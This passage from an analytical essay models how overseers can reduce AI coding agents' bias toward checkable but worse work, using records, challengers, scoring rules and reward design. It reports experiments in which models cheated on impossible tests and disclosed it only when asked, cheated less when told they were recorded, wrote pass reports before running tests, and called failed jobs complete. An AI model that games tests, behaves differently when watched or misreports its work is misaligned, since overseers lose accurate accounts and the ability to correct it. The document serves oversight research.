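That requires p to be only 0.2. An overseer who can reverse a decision can accept many proposals that would be reckless if permanent. This works only if the overseer notices a failure in time, which is easier with a service that produces wrong invoices than with one that slowly becomes difficult to change.

### Estimating the net cost

Suppose an overseer always requires the checkable option. Compared with accepting every proposal for a supposedly better but less checkable one, the average cost per task is

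s · [pG − (1 − p)D − k]

Here s is the share of tasks for which the agent has such a proposal, and p is the share of those proposals that are sound. A sound proposal is worth G more than the checkable option, an unsound one is worth D less, and k is the extra cost of overseeing the less checkable work. In the invoicing example G is 4 and D is 11. If s is 0.1 and k is zero, the requirement lowers the average value per task by 0.25 when p is 0.9 but raises it by 0.35 when p is 0.5.

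Researchers have measured only parts of this:

| Quantity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| How often a better but less checkable option exists (s) | Apparently none for AI agents |
| How often the agent's claim about it is true (p) | Apparently none for design work |
| The gain if the claim is true (G) | Maintainers' reviews show how far passing code falls short, but not what the best alternative was worth |
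| The loss if the claim is false (D) | Invented settings such as those of Farquhar and colleagues |
| The cost of checking (k) | People's speed and accuracy on school mathematics, from Kirchner and colleagues; over 40 hours per task to prepare the FrontierCode benchmark |
| Accuracy given up for legible answers | About 20 points in the 2024 work; 35 points with ordinary training and 0.1 with a translator in Kim and Lee |

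The best-measured quantity is the accuracy lost by making answers legible, but the measurements come from school mathematics, where right answers are easy to define. They are little help in estimating G for a redesign, because a patch and a redesign are different products, while a legible proof and an opaque one can reach the same answer.

An overseer could estimate p by accepting some redesigns on trial and following them long enough to see whether they were sound. If the threshold is 0.73, ten sound redesigns in a row would be fairly strong evidence that the agent is above it, since an agent exactly at the threshold would manage this less than 5% of the time. The same standard would require 44 in a row if the possible harm were 50, and 381 if it were 500. Each trial would itself risk the harm, and an agent that behaved well throughout might still behave differently on a task unlike those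 in the trials.

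## Records, challengers and rewards that reduce the bias

An overseer who suspects that an agent is passing over better options can require a record of every result, have someone look for faults, widen the checks, or give the checks less weight. The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias, since some work when the agent can hide bad results and others when the score leaves out part of the value.

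### Compulsory records

In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, a record that reveals every result removes the distortion, because the agent can no longer hide bad ones. The agent in an earlier example had an outcome weight of 0.2 and no such record. It chose a transparent project worth 4 on average, which was provable 80% of the time, over an opaque one worth 5, which was provable 40% of the time.

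Under a compulsory record, missing evidence is no longer a bad sign. An observer who expects the transparent project still estimates a value of 4 when no evidence appears, and the agent would get 4.52 by switching to the opaque project. If the observer expects the opaque project, the agent gets 5 by choosing it and 4.16 by switching away. The agent therefore chooses the opaque project, which is the first-best choice.

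A record does not help if a fixed rule gives proven results their full value and everything else zero. The transparent project then scores 3.2 on average and the opaque one 2. Revealing the failures changes neither score, because a proven failure scores zero, just as a missing result does. The invoicing company, for example, already sees every test result, and the agent still has reason to write the patch.

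Records are more useful when the agent decides what to report. In one case, Claude Code fitted 100 statistical models to a disputed question and reported one. A reviewer with all 100 results could see whether the reported one was typical, but reviewing them would take time.

The agent must also be unable to edit the record. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. A program outside the agent's reach kept a signed log of every command. After each of 55 cheats, Ghosh told the model that the task was finished and asked it to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the cheat. Before being asked, Sonnet had mentioned the cheat in none of its 47 cases, Opus in none of its 5, and Haiku in 2 of its 3.

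The models made these admissions after the task was over, when their reports could not affect the score. An agent that lost reward for each admission might learn to admit less.

Telling the agent that it was being recorded also reduced cheating. On 60 of the tasks, adding the sentence "This session is recorded." to Sonnet's instructions cut the number of cheats from 22 to 6, and a later repetition gave 24 and 6. Sonnet passed 29 of 30 solvable tasks with or without the sentence, which rules out a large loss of honest work but not a small one. A plain instruction not to cheat in this way cut the number to 1 without mentioning an observer, so the prospect of being caught may not be the main explanation.

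Ghosh also tested whether agents would hide their cheating, by giving some of them a second command tool that their instructions falsely described as unrecorded. These agents cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, and never through that tool. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a return to the original rate of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

In 5 of 40 runs in a further experiment, the agent wrote a report saying that the tests passed before it had run them. It corrected the report each time, so only the log showed the first version. But a language model found all 55 of the original cheats from the final reports alone, while fixed rules applied to the log and other host records found 27. The five sets of experiments cost $318 in model fees, so neither the log nor the question is expensive at this scale.

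An agent that writes an honest patch has nothing to confess. Ghosh's log recorded the agent's commands but not its reasoning, so a similar log for the invoicing service would not show that the agent had considered a redesign and dropped it.

### When rejected options go on the record

An overseer could require the agent to list the options it rejected. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, show how such a rule can backfire when people judge decisions with hindsight. In their model, a manager first decides which options to examine, then receives private information and picks one. Later, everybody learns which option would have been best. The manager bears a cost of

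K × (best result available in hindsight − result of the chosen option)

where K is the intensity of the scrutiny. Once the list of options is fixed, this cost does not distort the choice, because the best result in hindsight is the same whichever option the manager picks. But it can make her reluctant to put an option on the list.

In Cheung and Wang's example, a legacy project always yields 4. A novel project yields 8 in a good market and 0 in a bad one, and both markets are equally likely. A favourable signal raises the chance of a good market to three quarters, and an unfavourable signal lowers it to one quarter, so the novel project's expected yield is 6 after a favourable signal and 2 after an unfavourable one. A manager who examines both projects chooses the novel one after a favourable signal and the legacy one otherwise, for an average yield of 5.

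Her choice can look wrong in hindsight in two ways. The novel project may fail when the legacy project would have yielded 4, or she may choose the legacy project when the novel one would have yielded 8. Each happens one time in eight and yields 4 less than the alternative would have. If a rejected novel project stays off the record, only the first can count against her.

| Projects examined and recorded | Manager's payoff | Payoff if K = 1.5 |
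|---|---|---|
| Both examined, both recorded | 5 − K | 3.50 |
| Both examined, novel project recorded only if chosen | 5 − K/2 | 4.25 |
| Legacy project only | 4 | 4.00 |

When K is between 1 and 2, the manager examines the novel project if she may leave it off the record after rejecting it, but ignores it if she must record everything. This requirement therefore lowers the firm's average result from 5 to 4. The record would look complete, because she would have no rejected project to leave out.

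This result is theoretical. Cheung and Wang note that it fits an earlier finding that firms innovate more when their investors tolerate failure, but the earlier work did not test disclosure rules. An AI agent would behave like this manager only if its training or graders penalised it when a rejected option later turned out better. An overseer can avoid the problem by collecting the list of rejected options without scoring the agent against it.

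### A challenger with equal access to the evidence

An overseer can also let someone else disclose what the agent would hide. In the full model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, a challenger does this. The agent has evidence of the outcome with probability q₁, and the challenger has it with probability q₂. The agent shows outcomes above x̂, the outcome expected when neither shows evidence, and the challenger shows outcomes below it.

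The earlier choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 6 or 0 shows the effect. An agent that cared only about the observer's belief and had evidence half the time would get an average of 4.5 by secretly taking the gamble when the observer expected the sure 4. Adding a challenger who also has evidence half the time lowers that average to 3.5, so the agent takes the sure 4. If the gamble yields 6, the agent proves it half the time, and the observer's average belief is 5. If it yields 0, the challenger proves it half the time, and the average belief is 2.

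Theorem 5 generalises this. When the agent has at least as much access to evidence as the challenger, the equilibria are the same as in a game with no challenger and these values in place of α and q₁:

α̂ = α + (1 − α)q₂ and q̂₁ = (q₁ − q₂)/(1 − q₂)

A challenger therefore has the same effect as making the agent care more about true value and giving it less evidence to show. If q₁ and q₂ are equal, q̂₁ is zero and the agent makes the first-best choice, as long as α or the shared access is above zero. This holds even if the agent and the challenger tend to find evidence in the same cases.

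Suppose α is zero and the agent has evidence 80% of the time. Without a challenger, its worst equilibrium payoff is 0.83 of the first-best value. A challenger with evidence half the time changes α̂ to 0.5 and q̂₁ to 0.6, which raises the worst case to 0.87.

| Challenger's access (q₂) | Worst case, as a share of the first best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

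Most of the gain comes as the challenger's access to evidence approaches the agent's. When the challenger has more access than the agent, the worst-case result falls again, and once the challenger has evidence more than 96% of the time, that result is lower than with no challenger.

A challenger with better access to evidence makes the agent too cautious. Theorem 3 covers the extreme case in which only the challenger can have evidence, and it assumes that the agent cares at least partly about the observer's belief. If all projects share the same lowest and highest outcomes, the agent never chooses a project when a less risky one with the same average outcome is available. "Less risky" has the same strong sense here as in Theorem 1.

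For example, suppose the invoicing redesign is equally likely to be worth 16 or 4, an average of 10, and the patch is certainly worth 6. The observer expects the patch, and the challenger always has evidence. If the agent writes the redesign and it is worth 4, the challenger reveals this. If it is worth 16, the challenger stays silent and the observer still believes 6. The observer's belief therefore averages 5, and the agent keeps to the patch unless α is above 0.2. The redesign is also an equilibrium, because an observer who expected it would take the challenger's silence to mean 16.

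By Theorem 4, the worst case when only the challenger has evidence is

α / [α + (1 − α)q₂]

of the first-best value. With α at 0.2 and a challenger who always has evidence, this is 20%. As α approaches zero, the agent can lose almost everything, whereas an agent that is the only one with evidence keeps at least half.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove these theorems only for projects whose results are equally easy to prove. For projects that differ, their payoff formula suggests that if a challenger could prove the results of either the opaque or the transparent project 40% of the time, both choices would be equilibria. If the challenger could instead match the agent's access on each project, at 40% for the opaque one and 80% for the transparent one, the agent would choose the opaque project, as it does under a compulsory record. A challenger whose access matches the agent's only on average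 may therefore leave some of the bias in place.

A company could create a challenger by rewarding a second AI agent for lowering the first agent's grade. It would be hard to tell whether the two had equal access to evidence, especially about a redesign, which has more new code to find faults in. If a fixed rule already gives unconfirmed work a grade of zero, the challenger can't lower it further. The challenger can help more by attacking work that has already passed, for example by showing that a patch makes it harder to add a new tax rule.

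### Checks that cover more of the value

Held-out tests make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the tests it can see, but they do not measure the redesign's extra value, and the redesign may fail them just as often.

Expert review can measure more, and an overseer need not review every task. In the invoicing example, the redesign's expected test score is 1.4 below the patch's, and its true value is 4 higher. If experts replace the test score with the true value on a random share s of tasks, an agent that cares only about its score will choose the redesign when

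4s > 1.4(1 − s)

so the experts must review about 26% of tasks. If they recognise only a quarter of the redesign's advantage, the share rises to 58%. A company that could afford to review only 5% could instead make each reviewed task count about seven times as much, but then a few reviewers' mistakes would strongly affect what the agent learned.

*The Verification Horizon* describes expert review as faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, but too expensive to provide on the scale that training needs. The Qwen Team therefore tried four cheaper kinds of reward for different coding tasks:

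| Reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor that penalises shortcuts | Repairs to existing software | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| A model that judges web pages by operating them in a browser | Web pages | Score on a human-judged benchmark rose from 78 to 84 |
| Reactions from professional developers | Everyday programming | Repairs solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% to 59.8% |
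| An agent that inspects and tests a whole codebase | Building projects from a description | Benchmark score rose from 21.6 to 23.5 with equal amounts of training data |

The table can't be used to rank the rewards because the tasks and comparisons differ. The monitor that penalised shortcuts in training was also used to identify passes without shortcuts, so some of the first gain may come from shortcuts it missed. In the last experiment, training on all the available data gave a higher score (24.8) than training on the data the evaluating agent selected, which was about half as much.

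A wider check can remove a bias. Judges that saw only source code and screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. With the browser-based judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks. For the invoicing service, the equivalent would be a judge that tried to add a tax rule to the finished code.

The agent that inspected whole codebases is a less promising way to find unmeasured value. The Qwen Team measured its accuracy by how well it agreed with the original projects' tests. Given up to four versions and the best instructions, it picked the one with the highest test score 67% of the time. This does not show whether it could recognise a good design that the tests missed.

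Removing bad tests may help more directly. The team used a model to filter out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and left results on a third about the same. If such a filter raised a sound redesign's chance of passing from 40% to above the earlier break-even point of 54%, even an agent that only maximised its score would choose the redesign.

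### Later tasks as a test of earlier design

A company can also check later how easily the agent builds on its own work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, with 69 tasks that are each a chain of 5 to 15 software jobs. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it version by version to 5.5. Each job starts from the code the agent left after the previous one, and hidden checks usually test earlier features as well as new ones.

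Claude Opus 5.5 did best of nine models, passing 56.8% of the individual jobs but completing the whole chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of jobs that followed a passed job and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

Poor early design is one possible explanation for that difference. Strong models and easy chains also produce runs of passes, and a missing feature can make the next check fail too if that check covers earlier work. Zeng and colleagues plan to compare these results with those from jobs that start from a correct reference solution, which would separate the effect of the agent's earlier work from the difficulty of the job.

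The benchmark tests finished models and does not train them. To change what an agent prefers, training would have to credit the earlier design choice with the reward from later jobs. Suppose each later change to the invoicing service earns a reward of 3 if it succeeds, and succeeds 80% of the time after a redesign but 50% after a patch. The redesign then earns 0.9 more on average for each later change, so two changes are enough to make up the 1.4 it loses on the first day.

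This takes much longer than running a test suite. The time limits in Multi-step SWE total 10 to 60 hours per chain. Rewarding an agent for later results also encourages it to plan ahead in ways the overseer may not understand, and Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent this. A company might therefore show engineers the results of such chains, so that they can better judge a design when the agent proposes it, while still basing the agent's reward on their approval.

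### Reporting a better option that nobody can yet check

The agent could deliver the certified patch with a note that a redesign would probably be better. If the patch keeps its full score, the agent loses nothing by writing the note, and the company can decide whether to try the redesign.

Such notes can be valuable if they are accurate. Suppose the redesign has a 90% chance of being sound in half of cases and a 50% chance in the other half. With the earlier values of 10 for a sound redesign and −5 for an unsound one, redesigns average 8.5 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. A company that cannot tell the groups apart would average 5.5 with redesigns and 6 with patches, so it always chooses the patch. With accurate notes, it would choose the redesign in the first group and the patch in the second, and average 7.25.

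But writing a note takes the agent no effort, so the note may carry little information. From a sample of completion reports in Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues estimate that agents called the job complete and named no shortcoming in 73% of the jobs they passed, but also in 52% of those they failed. Jobs with such a report failed the hidden checks 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all jobs. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, as its jobs failed 26% of the time when it made such a report and 43% of the time overall. Even so, these reports concerned finished work that the agent could have tested further, whereas in a note about a redesign the agent predicts the result of work that nobody has done.

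The admissions that Ghosh collected suggest that an overseer should at least ask an agent for alternatives, because an agent that never volunteers one may still name one when asked. However, anyone could confirm those admissions by reading the code, which would not confirm a prediction about maintenance.

To make predictions credible, the company could ask for a probability and test some of the proposals. If the agent says that a redesign will be sound with probability p, the company later subtracts (1 − p)² from its reward if that was right and p² if it was wrong. When the agent's real estimate is t, its expected penalty is

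t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²

which is smallest when p equals t. An agent that believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says so and 0.33 if it says 90%. The company must choose some trials at random, including proposals with low stated probabilities, because otherwise the agent could avoid a test by sounding doubtful. These trials can be expensive when a bad redesign does lasting damage, so this method suits changes that the company can reverse.

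The agent must also have no larger incentive to exaggerate. If it earned a bonus of 1 whenever the company accepted a redesign, the extra penalty of 0.09 for saying 90% would not deter it. The company also should not give the patch a lower score because the agent admitted that something better exists. That would bring back the hindsight cost that Cheung and Wang describe, which the agent could avoid by never looking for a redesign.

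### Weaker rewards for measured results

When important value remains unmeasured, the overseer can reduce the reward for measured results. The standard argument for this uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder who neglects detail as soon as speed earns a bonus. In the earlier example based on Wang and Huang's model, where only correctness earned a reward, an AI agent with λ at 0.9 lost about 23% of the value. Cutting that reward from 1 to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 4.5%.

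In this model the agent's total effort is fixed, so a weaker reward only changes how the agent divides it. An AI model in training may also need the reward to learn how to write correct code. If its patches often fail, weakening the test reward could do more harm through extra errors than good through better design.

Reducing the reward for passing tests may also have no effect. The training algorithm described earlier divides by the spread of the rewards, so halving every reward still trains the model to favour patches almost as strongly as before. A developer would instead have to give tests a smaller share of a combined reward, train for fewer steps, or penalise the model more strongly for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

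*The Verification Horizon* shows that using a feedback signal more aggressively can make a model worse. The Qwen Team trained a model to imitate past conversations and gave less weight to responses that users had disliked. A weight of 0.8 raised the average score on three software benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and removing those responses lowered it to 37.2%. The team's explanation is that the disliked responses still contained useful examples of language. The experiment supports using imperfect signals cautiously, but it does not show that weaker test rewards lead to better designs.

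Ben-Porath and colleagues consider going further and paying company managers only for the final outcome. Managers would then make the first-best choice. But they need an income before the outcome is known, and it is hard to take money back if the project fails. Shareholders who may have to sell early would also want to reward good news as soon as it appeared, whatever the original contract said. An AI agent does not need a salary, but its developer would have to wait months to learn how easy a service was to maintain, and would face similar pressure to use the quick scores in the meantime.

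A developer can still choose where to apply strong rewards. The invoicing company might refuse any version that computes a wrong total and give no extra reward for passing sooner or changing fewer lines. If sound patches and sound redesigns then passed equally often, even a small concern for true value would lead the agent to the redesign. An agent without that concern would have no reason to prefer either, and the company would need another signal, such as an engineer's judgement, to get the better design.
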